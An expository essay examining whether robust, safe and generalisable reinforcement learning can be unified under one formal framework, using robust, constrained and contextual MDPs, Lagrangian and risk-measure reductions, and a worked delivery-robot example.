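# Can robust, safe and generalisable reinforcement learning share one formal framework?

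## The three problems and the models behind them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise reward. It suits tasks where the goal is easy to state but the method is hard to specify. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where the goal is clearly to take the opponent's king but how to do so isn't obvious.

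Trial and error is expensive on a real machine, so researchers often train an agent in a simulator and then move it to the real world. The simulator never matches the real world exactly. Moos, Hansel and colleagues report in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a slight change in mass or friction can determine whether the agent succeeds. The usual tests do not reveal this sensitivity. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues report in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that much RL research evaluates an agent on exactly the environment it trained on, and that such agents often fail when only the random seed that sets up the episode changes.

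Three lines of research try to make RL usable outside the laboratory. Robust RL seeks agents that still do well when the environment differs from the model. Safe RL limits harm. Generalisable RL seeks agents that do well in environments they never met in training. Anyone deploying a robot wants all three, but each line of research has its own mathematical model, and researchers disagree about whether one formal framework can cover them all. The three models do derive from a common earlier one.

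### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At every step the agent observes the state, acts, collects a reward and lands in a new state. The probabilities of that new state depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier, which is what the word "Markov" refers to. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

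$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi,P), \qquad J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The formula assumes that there is one correct $P$, that a single number captures everything anyone cares about, and that the agent is trained and used in the same environment. Robust RL drops the first assumption, safe RL the second, and generalisable RL the third.

A small example shows how much these choices matter. A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a site, and its only decision is which path to take from the depot. The short path crosses a smooth floor, and the robot earns 10 if it arrives and 0 if it falls. The long path avoids the smooth floor, and the robot never falls and always earns 8. The site may be dry, damp or wet, and the chance of a fall on the short path is 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3 respectively. Because there is only one decision, the discount factor plays no part, and the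 expected return of the short path is 10 times the chance of not falling.

| | Dry site | Damp site | Wet site | Average, sites equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path: expected return | 9.8 | 9 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Short path: chance of a fall | 2% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Long path: expected return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Long path: chance of a fall | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two paths have the same expected return when the chance of a fall is 0.2. If the operator knows the site and cares about falls only because they lose the parcel's reward, the problem is an ordinary MDP and is easy to solve. The short path is best at the dry and damp sites, and the long path is best at the wet one. The problem gets harder when the operator doesn't know the site or cares about falls apart from the lost reward.

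### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Robust RL grew out of concern about estimation errors. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui observe that the best policy for an MDP is very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these probabilities are in practice far from accurate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, addresses the same sensitivity by giving each state-action pair a set of possible transition distributions instead of a single one.

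The resulting model is the robust MDP. It replaces the single transition function $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, a collection of transition functions that might be the true one, and it scores a policy by its worst expected return over the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi,P).$$

Moos and colleagues interpret this as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen it then picks the transition function that gives that policy the lowest return. For the robot, $\mathcal{U}$ holds three transition functions, one per site. If the robot takes the short path, the adversary picks the wet site, where the return is 7. The long path returns at least 8 at every site. A robot with this objective therefore takes the long path, however rare wet sites are, because the formula contains no probabilities over sites.

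The worst case in a robust MDP is the worst set of odds. Moos and colleagues contrast this with an earlier design by Heger, in which the adversary chooses the worst outcome at every step. Under Heger's rule, the short path would be worth 0 even at the dry site, because the robot could fall there. In the robust MDP, the adversary chooses only the site, and the robot still gets the average over falling and not falling at that site.

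Uncertainty can enter elsewhere too. Moos and colleagues sort robust methods by whether the adversary controls the transition function, forces that push on the agent's body, the agent's actions, or the agent's observations. A slippery floor changes the transitions, while a smear on the robot's camera changes the observations, and a policy that copes with one may not cope with the other. A description of a policy as "robust" is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the policy is robust to.

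Worst-case scoring makes policies cautious. Moos and colleagues note that it tends to produce policies with mediocre results across the possible models in return for a better worst case, and that a policy trained without robustness does better when the original model was already close to the truth. At the dry site, the robust robot gives up 1.8 on every trip. A distributionally robust MDP can soften this by letting the adversary choose among probability distributions over environments instead of among the environments themselves. Suppose the operator cannot say how often each kind of site comes up but is sure that wet sites make up at most 40% of the work. With that limit, the worst mixture is 40% wet and 60% damp, the short path earns 8.2 under it, and the robot should take the short path after all.

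### When harm needs its own limit

None of this treats a fall as anything worse than a lost reward. If a fall also endangers a passer-by, the operator could subtract a penalty from the reward, but then someone has to choose its size, and results depend heavily on the choice. The constrained MDP keeps harm in a separate account. It adds a cost function $C(s,a)$ to the MDP and asks for the best return among policies whose expected total cost stays under a limit $\kappa$:

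$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\kappa.$$

If a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the expected cost is the chance of a fall. Suppose the limit is 0.05. At the dry site, the short path meets this limit, with falls on 2% of trips, and earns 9.8. At the damp site, always taking the short path exceeds the limit. But a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the paths falls on 5% of trips and earns 8.5, more than the 8 it earns on the long path. The best policy under a constraint may well be a random mixture like this, which an ordinary MDP never requires.

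At the damp site, an unsafe policy (always take the short path, for 9) earns more than the best safe one. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls this temptation, and treats tempting policies as a main difficulty of safe RL because a learner that follows the reward drifts towards them. Where there are no tempting policies, ordinary reward maximisation is safe. At the wet site, for example, the short path earns less than the long one, so the limit makes no difference.

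An expected total is only one thing that a designer might limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez set out several others:

- the average cost per step;
- the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold;
- the cost at each single step, which must never pass its limit.

For a robot that can fall once per trip, limiting the expected number of falls and limiting the probability of a fall come to the same thing. Over a long shift they come apart, because an average can look acceptable while hiding a few catastrophic days. Designers must also decide when the limit applies. Xu and colleagues separate safe deployment, where only the finished policy has to respect the limit, from safe exploration, where every policy tried on the way must respect it too. A robot that learns about wet floors by falling on them can meet the first standard and not the second. (The word "safe" has other uses in the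 literature, some of which have nothing to do with cost limits.)

The constrained MDP has a single $P$, like the ordinary MDP, and its limit applies only under that $P$. If the operator checks the 5% limit only at the dry site, the short path passes. The same policy reaches twice the limit at the damp site and six times the limit at the wet one.

### When training and use take place in different environments

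The contextual MDP represents a range of environments in one model. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, using websites as the motivating example. A visitor's age, gender, location and device affect how they move from page to page, but stay fixed during a visit. The model combines all such background facts into one variable, the context. Each context $c$ determines an MDP with its own transition probabilities and rewards, and all these MDPs share the same states and actions. For the robot, the context is the slipperiness of the floor.

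Hallak and colleagues wanted an agent that works out the hidden context as it goes along. Research on generalisation has taken over the model for a different purpose, which is to separate training from testing. In the version of Kirk and colleagues there is a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The agent may interact only with the training contexts, and its score is its expected return on the test contexts. If $\rho_{\text{train}}$ and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ are the distributions from which the contexts come and $P_c$ is the transition function in context $c$, the problem is

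$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi,P_c)\big],\qquad \text{with } \pi \text{ learned only from contexts } c\sim\rho_{\text{train}}.$$

The reward may also depend on the context, though for the robot it does not. If the agent gets no further training in the test contexts, its performance there is called zero-shot generalisation. The standard illustration is Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. Researchers usually train an agent for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game, then score it on the full range of levels.

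With three equally likely sites in the test distribution, the robot should take the short path, which averages 8.6 against 8. It then falls on 14% of its trips, and these falls enter the formula only as lost reward.

Kirk and colleagues also define a generalisation gap, the average return in training minus the average return in testing. If the robot trains at the dry and damp sites and is tested at the wet site, the short path earns 9.4 in training and 7 in testing, a gap of 2.4. The long path has a gap of zero, but an agent that acts at random would probably have the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues recommend using it alongside the test return.

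Performance depends heavily on whether the agent can see the context. If the robot has a sensor that measures the floor before it sets out, it can take the short path at the dry and damp sites and the long path at the wet one. The average return rises to about 8.9 and the average rate of falls drops to 4%. But the 5% limit holds only on average, since the robot still falls on one trip in ten at the damp site.

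Kirk and colleagues think it almost certainly impossible to prove from the structure of a contextual MDP alone that an agent will generalise, since one can always construct test contexts that have nothing in common with the training ones. For example, one can't predict from training at dry sites how an agent will perform at wet ones without an assumption about how friction affects the chance of a fall. They also argue that "better generalisation" is underspecified as a research goal without further assumptions, and that a method that helps in some settings can do harm in others.

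### The call for one framework

The boundaries between the models were never very firm. Hallak and colleagues noted that a contextual MDP can be viewed as a robust MDP with an uncertainty set in which fixing one transition probability fixes all the others. Kirk and colleagues instead treat robust RL as a sub-problem of generalisation. At least two proposals therefore place one field inside the other, but in opposite directions, and neither includes safety.

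Xu and colleagues surveyed all three problems. They argued that earlier surveys had covered safety, robustness or generalisation but never all three, although a self-driving car needs them all. It must cope with tampered camera images, avoid crashes during and after training, and drive in cities and weather it did not train in. They aimed to bring the three areas into "a unified framework", and they listed how the properties relate as one of the questions for future research.

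They offer hypotheses about that relation, and label them as such. One is that each property may reduce task performance. A safe agent may avoid regions where the rewards are high. An agent trained against disturbances may learn a policy so smooth that it no longer reacts sharply when it should, and an agent trained on many tasks may do worse on any one of them because its network has limited capacity. The robot example partly supports this. The long path earns 0.6 less on average than the short one, in exchange for a guaranteed 8. At the wet site, however, the robust choice, the safe choice and the highest-earning choice are the same path, so the loss depends on where the robot is.

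The survey's other hypothesis is that the three properties overlap. A policy that withstands noise in its observations generalises to states close to those it trained on. A policy that works in unseen environments is robust to uncertain dynamics. Nobody should call an agent safe if it is safe only in familiar surroundings or only while no one interferes with it. These claims are hard to dispute as descriptions of what people want from a deployed system, but they are weaker as mathematics, because an overlap between two goals does not mean that a method for achieving one will achieve the other. For the link between safety and robustness, the survey relies mainly on one study, which found that a policy that is safe without noise may be unsafe under attack. That result shows that safety can fail without robustness, but not that robustness brings safety.

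Xu and colleagues come closest to a formal connection when they discuss certificates, which are proofs that a policy will behave acceptably within stated bounds. In their account, a certificate of robustness concerns individual inputs. It could guarantee, for example, that no small change to a particular camera image will alter the robot's choice of path. A certificate of generalisation concerns a distribution of inputs, and could guarantee that the average return across the sites where the company operates will not fall below some figure. They describe the first as covering a worst-case shift and the second a natural one, and suggest that techniques for one might carry over to the other. This distinction suits camera noise better than slippery floors, because in the robust MDP, which the same survey presents, the adversary changes a whole transition function rather than an input. A guarantee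 about wet floors therefore doesn't clearly fit either category.

The survey provides a common vocabulary for the three problems by building each on the MDP, but it gives each its own formula. Robust RL is a maximum over policies of a minimum over an uncertainty set, safe RL is a maximum under a cost limit, and generalisable RL is a maximum over one distribution of contexts after training on another. No formula in the survey covers all three. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions that the links between safety and the other two properties have yet to be thoroughly explained. They also describe designing a system that is safe, robust, generalisable and good at its task as an open problem that few have studied.

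### What a unification would have to do

In the robot example, worst-case scoring selects the long path. An average over equally likely sites selects the short path, and so does a 5% limit on falls that the operator checks only at the dry site. Each answer follows correctly from a respectable model, and the example makes it fairly clear that we lack a way to choose between them. A single framework would have to provide one, or at least identify what further fact would settle the choice. It is reasonable to expect any candidate to meet four requirements.

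1. It can express all three goals. There must be room in it for an environment that nobody knows exactly, for a limit on harm that extra reward cannot buy off, and for a difference between the environments of training and those of use. A framework that reproduces the robust MDP and the contextual MDP but turns falls back into lost reward has left something out.

2. It can still be solved. Stating a combined problem is cheap, and the robot's has two actions and three sites. At realistic sizes even the robust MDP alone is intractable for uncertainty sets in general. The efficient methods rely on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case may be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action. Adding limits and a distribution of contexts does not make this any easier.

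3. Its guarantees survive the combination. A proof that the short path keeps falls under 5% at the dry site is a sound proof, and it is worth nothing at the wet site. Similarly, a guarantee about average return over sites promises nothing about any particular site. If a framework accepts guarantees of different kinds as its ingredients, it has to state what holds once they are together.

4. Someone can say where its uncertainty sets and costs come from. Had the worst site carried a fall risk of 0.15 instead of 0.3, the short path would have earned at least 8.5 everywhere, and worst-case scoring would have chosen it. The decision therefore lies in the uncertainty set as much as in the formula, and Xu and colleagues list the choice of that set among the unsolved problems of the field. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives one answer, which is to derive it from data: take a record of past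 behaviour, construct a region that contains the true parameters with a probability fixed in advance, and protect the policy against everything in the region. For a site with a long log of deliveries this is a good answer. For a site that no robot has visited there is no log, and a person has to decide how wet a floor might be. The 5% limit on falls does not come from data at any site. Someone has to choose it and be able to defend it.

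## The view that all three are worst-case problems

The robust MDP lets an adversary choose the transition function. One possible common framework keeps the adversary but changes what it controls. An adversary that sets the penalty for a fall gives the constrained MDP, and one that shifts the mix of sites gives a form of generalisation. The papers behind this view each cover only part of it, and some parts are much better supported than others.

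Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, give a very general version of the formula. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking each action in each state:

$$\lambda_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The robot makes only one decision, so its occupancy measure is how often it takes each path. If it takes the short path with probability $p$, the weights are $p$ for the short path and $1-p$ for the long one. The expected return is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these weights (and by $1/(1-\gamma)$ in longer tasks). At the damp site, it is $9p+8(1-p)=8+p$.

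A utility is any score that one can compute from the occupancy measure. The expected return is a utility, and so is a measure of how evenly the agent visits the states. Liu and colleagues let an adversary choose the utility from an uncertainty set $\Xi$ after seeing the policy. They minimise a cost, but with the sign switched so that higher is better, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ U_\xi(\lambda_\pi).$$

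If $\Xi$ contains a single utility, the adversary has nothing to choose. If $\Xi$ is a set of reward functions and the utility is the expected return, the formula describes a robust MDP with uncertain rewards and known transitions. This is their Proposition 1, and its proof requires little more than the change of sign.

### Limits on harm

Constraints take more work. The adversary's choice is now a number $\xi\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on breaking the limit. Writing $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy, the problem becomes

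$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\ge 0}\ \Big[J(\pi)-\xi\big(J_C(\pi)-\kappa\big)\Big].$$

If a policy breaks the limit, $J_C(\pi)-\kappa$ is positive, and the adversary can push the score to minus infinity by raising the Lagrange multiplier without bound. If the policy keeps the limit, a positive multiplier cannot lower its score, so the adversary sets the multiplier to zero and the score is the ordinary return. The policy with the highest worst-case score therefore solves the constrained MDP. With several limits, the adversary sets one multiplier for each.

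At the damp site with a 5% limit on falls, the score is $8+p-\xi(0.1p-0.05)$. Any $p$ above 0.5 breaks the limit, so the best choice is again the coin toss, $p=0.5$, which earns 8.5.

Unbounded Lagrange multipliers are awkward to compute with, and Liu and colleagues require $\Xi$ to be bounded. Their Proposition 2 therefore assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to keep every cost strictly below its limit. Taking the long path meets this requirement because it never leads to a fall. Under Slater's condition the optimal multipliers are finite, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the constrained problem is equivalent to one in which the adversary chooses from any closed, bounded, convex set of multipliers that contains an optimal one.

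The proof supports a weaker conclusion. It establishes that the optimal score is the same, but not that the same policies attain it. The optimal price at the damp site is 10, because taking the short path all the time instead of never earns 1 more and adds 0.1 falls. The outcome depends on where the operator caps the price:

| Highest price the adversary may set | Score of the coin toss | Score of always taking the short path | Best policy |
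|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 8.75 | Always the short path (10% falls) |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Any mixture between the two |
| 20 | 8.5 | 8 | The coin toss (5% falls) |

With a cap of 10, the set contains the optimal price and the optimal score is correct, but a policy that falls twice as often as the limit allows also achieves that score. If the set contains only the price 10, which Proposition 2 permits, every policy scores 8.5. The operator needs a cap strictly above the optimal price to be sure of getting a policy that respects the limit.

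For a single limit, a short argument shows how high the cap must be. At the optimal price $\xi^*$, no policy scores more than the constrained optimum, which is 8.5 here. The long path scores $8+0.05\,\xi^*$, so $\xi^*$ is at most $0.5/0.05=10$. In general,

$$\xi^*\ \le\ \frac{\text{best return within the limit}-\text{return of the Slater policy}}{\text{limit}-\text{expected cost of the Slater policy}}.$$

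The operator doesn't know the 8.5 in advance, but no trip earns more than 10, so a cap of $(10-8)/0.05=40$ is safe. The bound grows as the Slater policy comes closer to the limit. It also requires that any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures be achievable, which is true in a finite MDP. Neural-network policies may lack this property, and then there can be a duality gap.

The set of penalties is a strange uncertainty set. Raising the cap from 20 to 40 changes nothing, whereas adding an even wetter site to the robot's set of sites can change its decision. The penalties are also used to enforce a limit that someone has already chosen, not to estimate how bad a fall is. The reduction is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that a limit on harm and ignorance of the environment are the same kind of thing.

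Liu and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmful answers. One existing scoring model supplied the reward for helpfulness and another the cost for harmfulness, and the average cost had to stay at or below 0. The model generated eight answers to each prompt. Before each model update, the algorithm adjusted the weight on the cost in ten steps of size 0.5, so a batch whose average cost was 1 above the limit raised the weight by 5 unless the weight reached its cap. Training ran for up to 20,000 steps, with five random seeds.

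The combined objective, the cost-adjusted score that the algorithm minimises, fell steadily and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of convergence. They give no results for the cost itself or for how often answers broke the limit, and no value for the cap on the price. These omissions matter because an optimiser can converge to a policy that breaks the limit, as it does at the damp site with a cap of 5. Their convergence theorem does not resolve this either, because it requires the utility to be strongly concave in $\xi$, roughly meaning that it curves downwards at some minimum rate, and a score that is linear in the price has no curvature. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a language model, but it is not evidence that the model became safe.

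The same formula covers goals that no sum of rewards can express. In Liu and colleagues' other example, the agent should explore widely, and its utility measures how well its visits cover every direction in a space of features. The adversary distorts the features within a fixed distance. The inner problem is then no longer concave, and simple alternating updates can cycle. Liu and colleagues add terms that keep each update close to the previous point, and they prove convergence to a stationary point, which need not be the best policy, under a further assumption about the direction of the gradients. They tested this method on a problem with 10 states and 5 actions.

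The transitions stay fixed in both examples. This works for the robot because it makes only one decision, so an unknown floor amounts to an unknown reward of 9.8, 9 or 7 for the short path. In a longer task, the floor also affects where the robot ends up, which changes the occupancy measure. The framework therefore includes the constrained MDP but not, as it stands, the robust MDP with uncertain transitions.

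### Penalties in place of adversaries

Many training methods regularise a policy by subtracting a penalty from its value, often to keep the policy random or close to an earlier one. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that such penalties are equivalent to worst cases over rewards. This brings a large family of standard methods into the unifying view's worst-case form, and it suggests a way to solve robust problems with little computation.

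The basic step takes one line. Let $\pi_s$ be the list of action probabilities in state $s$ and $r_0$ the list of estimated rewards. Suppose the true rewards differ from the estimates by an error $e$ of length at most $\alpha$. Then the worst expected reward in that state is

$$\min_{\|e\|\le\alpha}\ \langle \pi_s,\ r_0+e\rangle=\langle\pi_s,r_0\rangle-\alpha\,\|\pi_s\|,$$

because the adversary does most damage by pointing the error directly against the policy. The minimisation disappears and a penalty of $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$ takes its place. The length $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two actions, so the penalty favours randomising.

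At the damp site with $\alpha=2$, a robot that always takes the short path has a worst-case return of 7. Its worst-case return is higher if it takes the short path on about 69% of trips. The adversary's best reply is then to cut the short path's return by 1.82 and the long path's by 0.82, which leaves both at 7.18.

When the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty gains a second term:

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha^{r}+\gamma\,\alpha^{P}\,\|v\|\big),$$

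where $\alpha^r$ and $\alpha^P$ are the radii of the errors in the rewards and in the transitions, and $v$ lists the values of all the states. The value function appears because a transition error sends the agent to the wrong state, and the damage depends on what the states are worth. The penalty then depends on the quantity that the algorithm is trying to compute. Derman and colleagues show that repeated updates still settle on a unique answer if the transition radius is small enough. Their condition is strict. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 states, the radius must be below about 0.001.

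Within that range, the penalty can save a lot of computing time. On a 5-by-5 grid, evaluating one policy took 0.008 seconds with no robustness, 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an explicit adversary. Finding the best policy took 0.01, 0.03 and 118.6 seconds, respectively. The explicit method solved a separate optimisation problem at every update, so a more specialised solver would probably narrow the gap. The comparison still shows that a worst-case objective does not always require a slow search for the worst case.

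A technical weakness of the transition result, as Derman and colleagues state it, is that the ball of possible errors includes some that produce invalid probabilities. The penalty therefore guards against some transition functions that cannot exist. As a result, adding the same constant to every reward changes $\|v\|$, and with it the penalty, although this would not affect the choice of policy in a proper robust MDP.

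The unifying view has a more serious difficulty with the most widely used penalties. Entropy, a measure of how random a policy is, is often added to the objective as a bonus. To reproduce this bonus, Derman and colleagues have the adversary add at least $\ln(1/\pi_s(a))$ to the reward of each action $a$. The adversary adds as little as it can, so the average addition equals the entropy. The uncertainty set that reproduces the penalty for moving away from a reference policy differs from the set for entropy only by a constant for each action. Both sets change whenever the policy changes. But an uncertainty set should describe what the designer doesn't know about the environment, and a site's true rewards don't depend on how often the robot takes a path. If the set may depend on the policy, any penalty can be written as a worst case, since the set can contain just that penalty. The entropy result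 is therefore closer to a change of notation than to the real link between regularisation and robustness shown for a ball fixed in advance.

### Risk

An operator may know exactly how likely each outcome is and still care more about the bad ones. A risk measure expresses this by assigning a single score to a random return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* sets out the conditions under which such a score is a worst case in disguise. The measure must be coherent, which means that it has four properties:

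- a return that is never lower gets a score that is no lower;
- adding a fixed amount to the return adds the same amount to the score;
- multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number;
- a blend of two returns scores at least as much as the same blend of their scores.

For any coherent measure $\rho$ on finitely many outcomes there is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions such that

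$$\rho(X)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

This is the dual form. The ordinary average and the worst possible outcome are both coherent, but the variance is not. The set for the average contains only the true distribution, and the set for the worst possible outcome contains every distribution over the possible outcomes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of cases, lies between these extremes. The adversary may choose any distribution that gives no outcome more than $1/\lambda$ times its true probability.

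Suppose the robot takes the short path and the three sites are equally likely, with expected returns of 9.8, 9 and 7. At $\lambda=1$ the adversary cannot change the weights, and the score is the average, 8.6. At $\lambda=2/3$ no site can have a weight above one half, so the adversary splits the weight equally between the wet and damp sites, and the score is 8. At $\lambda=1/3$ it can put all the weight on the wet site, and the score is 7. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 1/3 therefore moves the score from the average, which generalisation research uses, to the worst case, which robust RL uses. The long path scores 8 at every $\lambda$, so the robot prefers the short path when $\lambda$ is above 2/3.

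The result depends on what counts as a case. The calculation above treats each site as a case and averages over falls within it. If each trip is a case, the short path earns 10 with probability 0.86 and 0 with probability 0.14, and the scores are lower:

| Fraction of cases | CVaR of the short path over sites | CVaR of the short path over trips |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Worst two thirds | 8 | 7.9 |
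| Worst third | 7 | 5.8 |
| Worst tenth | 7 | 0 |

As the fraction shrinks, CVaR over sites approaches the robust MDP, and CVaR over trips approaches Heger's rule, under which the adversary picks the outcome itself. An operator who asks for "the worst tenth" without saying what it is a tenth of could mean either. (One can also apply a risk measure to an agent's beliefs about its environment, which belongs to a different view of the whole problem.)

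The dual form covers one random number, whereas an MDP unfolds over many steps. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend the link to whole trajectories. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, under the condition that the new probabilities are valid and that the product along every path stays within a budget:

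$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta.$$

Chow and colleagues prove that the worst expected cost under this budget equals the CVaR of the total cost over the worst $1/\eta$ of cases. This follows from the dual form of CVaR, in which the adversary may raise the probability of any complete path by a factor of at most $\eta$. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, so a change to the path's probability can be split into changes to the step probabilities. On this basis, they propose CVaR as a unified framework for planning when outcomes vary and the model is inaccurate.

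For example, if the cost is the number of heads in three fair coin tosses, the average cost is 1.5. The worst half of the eight possible sequences is the four with at least two heads, and their average cost is 2.25. An adversary with a budget of 2 can raise the overall average to that level by giving each of those four sequences a probability of one quarter.

To do so, the adversary has to remember the tosses. After two heads it leaves the third coin fair, but after a tail and then a head it makes the third coin certain to land heads. The latest coin shows heads in both cases, so an adversary who sees only that coin cannot reach 2.25. In the statement by Chow and colleagues, the factors depend only on the time and on the previous and next states. The equality therefore holds in this example only if the state also records the number of heads so far, or if the adversary can use the whole history.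 *Robust Markov Decision Processes* states the result in terms of the whole history.

This memory makes the problem hard. The budget ties together choices in different states and at different times, which breaks rectangularity. Applying CVaR at each step instead of once to the total restores rectangularity, but it also renews the budget at every toss. The adversary then makes each coin land heads for certain, and the cost is 3, which is the result for the worst eighth of cases instead of the worst half. Applying CVaR at each step can also give different scores to two policies whose total returns have the same distribution, just because the rewards arrive at different times. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, under fairly general assumptions the only coherent risk measures without this defect are the average and the worst outcome. The operator therefore can't get both the intermediate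 values of CVaR over whole trajectories and the convenience of step-by-step planning in the same simple model.

### New environments

An adversary who chooses among distributions, which softened the robust MDP earlier, can also stand in for the unknown test distribution $\rho_{\text{test}}$ of a contextual MDP. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces that distribution with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of candidates:

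$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\rho\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,P_c)\big].$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the test distribution, the formula is the usual generalisation objective. If it contains every distribution over contexts, the adversary can put all its weight on the worst context, and the problem is a robust MDP. For sets between these two, the expected test return is at least the worst-case value whenever the true test distribution lies in $\mathcal{V}$. The best argument for treating generalisation as a worst-case problem is that it gives this bound on return in new environments under a stated assumption.

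The shape of the set affects which changes the robot is protected against. Suppose the robot trains at dry and damp sites in equal numbers. A CVaR set only reweights contexts that already have some probability, and the wet site has none. The score of the short path never drops below 9, however small the fraction, so the robot will take that path onto a wet floor, where it earns 7. CVaR over the training sites protects against a change in how often familiar sites come up, but not against unfamiliar sites.

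Wasserstein distance is better suited to this purpose. It measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Here, the distance between two floors is the difference in their chance of a fall. An adversary with a budget of $w$ can then raise the average chance of a fall by $w$, so the short path's worst-case return is $9.4-10w$ until all the weight is on the wet site. An equal mix of the three sites is 0.08 from the training mix, so a budget of 0.08 covers it and guarantees a return of at least 8.6. If the budget exceeds 0.14, the robot should take the long path.

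But this guarantee requires the operator to know what return a policy would get on wet floors, which training at dry and damp sites cannot show. Here the operator can calculate it from the formula for the return as a function of the chance of a fall. For a policy with many steps, the operator would need a simulator that can produce wet floors. The reduction therefore replaces the question of generalisation with the questions of how far the test distribution may lie from the training distribution and how policies behave in the environments to which the adversary may give weight. Generalisation still depends on assumptions, as Kirk and colleagues point out, but the reduction makes them explicit.

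Another difficulty is the timing of changes in the environment. In the standard distributionally robust MDP, nature draws a new transition function at every step, independently for each state, and the agent never observes the draw. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that this model is equivalent to an ordinary robust MDP, provided that the set of average transition functions is closed, bounded and convex. For the agent, a new unseen draw has the same effect as the average transition function. If the floor changed at random before every trip, three equally likely sites would be indistinguishable from one site with a 14% chance of a fall.

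A contextual MDP usually draws its context once per episode. The floor stays the same for the whole shift, so an early slip is evidence about the rest of it. Averaging the transition functions discards this evidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* treats the single draw as a separate model, and describes it as intractable in general, even when there are only two possible transition functions with known probabilities. The tractable theory of distributional robustness therefore does not cover the contexts that generalisation research studies.

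As a matter of definition, nothing prevents one adversary from controlling both the distribution of contexts and the price of harm:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\rho\in\mathcal{V},\ \xi\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\Big[J(\pi,P_c)-\xi\big(J_C(\pi,P_c)-\kappa\big)\Big].$$

If a policy breaks the limit under any distribution in $\mathcal{V}$, the adversary picks that distribution and a very large penalty weight. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero and picks the distribution with the lowest return. With training at dry and damp sites, a Wasserstein budget of 0.08 and a 5% limit, the robot should take the short path on about 36% of trips, for a guaranteed return of about 8.21. None of the separate models produced this answer, and the formula can express all three goals, as a common framework must.

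The limit in this solution applies to the average over sites. At a wet site the robot would fall on about 11% of trips. An operator who wants the limit to hold at every site has to let the adversary put all its weight on any one site, and then the best policy is to take the long path.

### What the reduction leaves out

Critics of this view can point to limits that must hold at every step. A penalty on the expected total harm permits a bad step if good ones make up for it. A rule that the robot must never fall also leaves no policy strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the bound on the penalty is of no use. Defenders can fairly reply that harm can be scored by its worst possible outcome, which is a coherent risk measure and so has a dual form. The short path then fails the test at every site, because the robot could fall even at the dry one. The problem keeps its worst-case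 form but now has two uncertainty sets, one over sites for the return and one over outcomes for the harm. The formula does not determine which harms deserve the stricter treatment, so the designer has to decide.

The reduction also concerns only the finished policy. In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, the penalty for exceeding the limit rises after a batch of answers has exceeded it. This delay may not matter much for a language model in a laboratory, whose answers go to a scoring model, but a robot training on a real floor would already have fallen by the time the penalty rose. Defenders can reasonably argue that a framework should define the goal and leave the learning method to determine how to reach it, but this leaves safe exploration, which Xu and colleagues count as part of safe RL, outside the unification.

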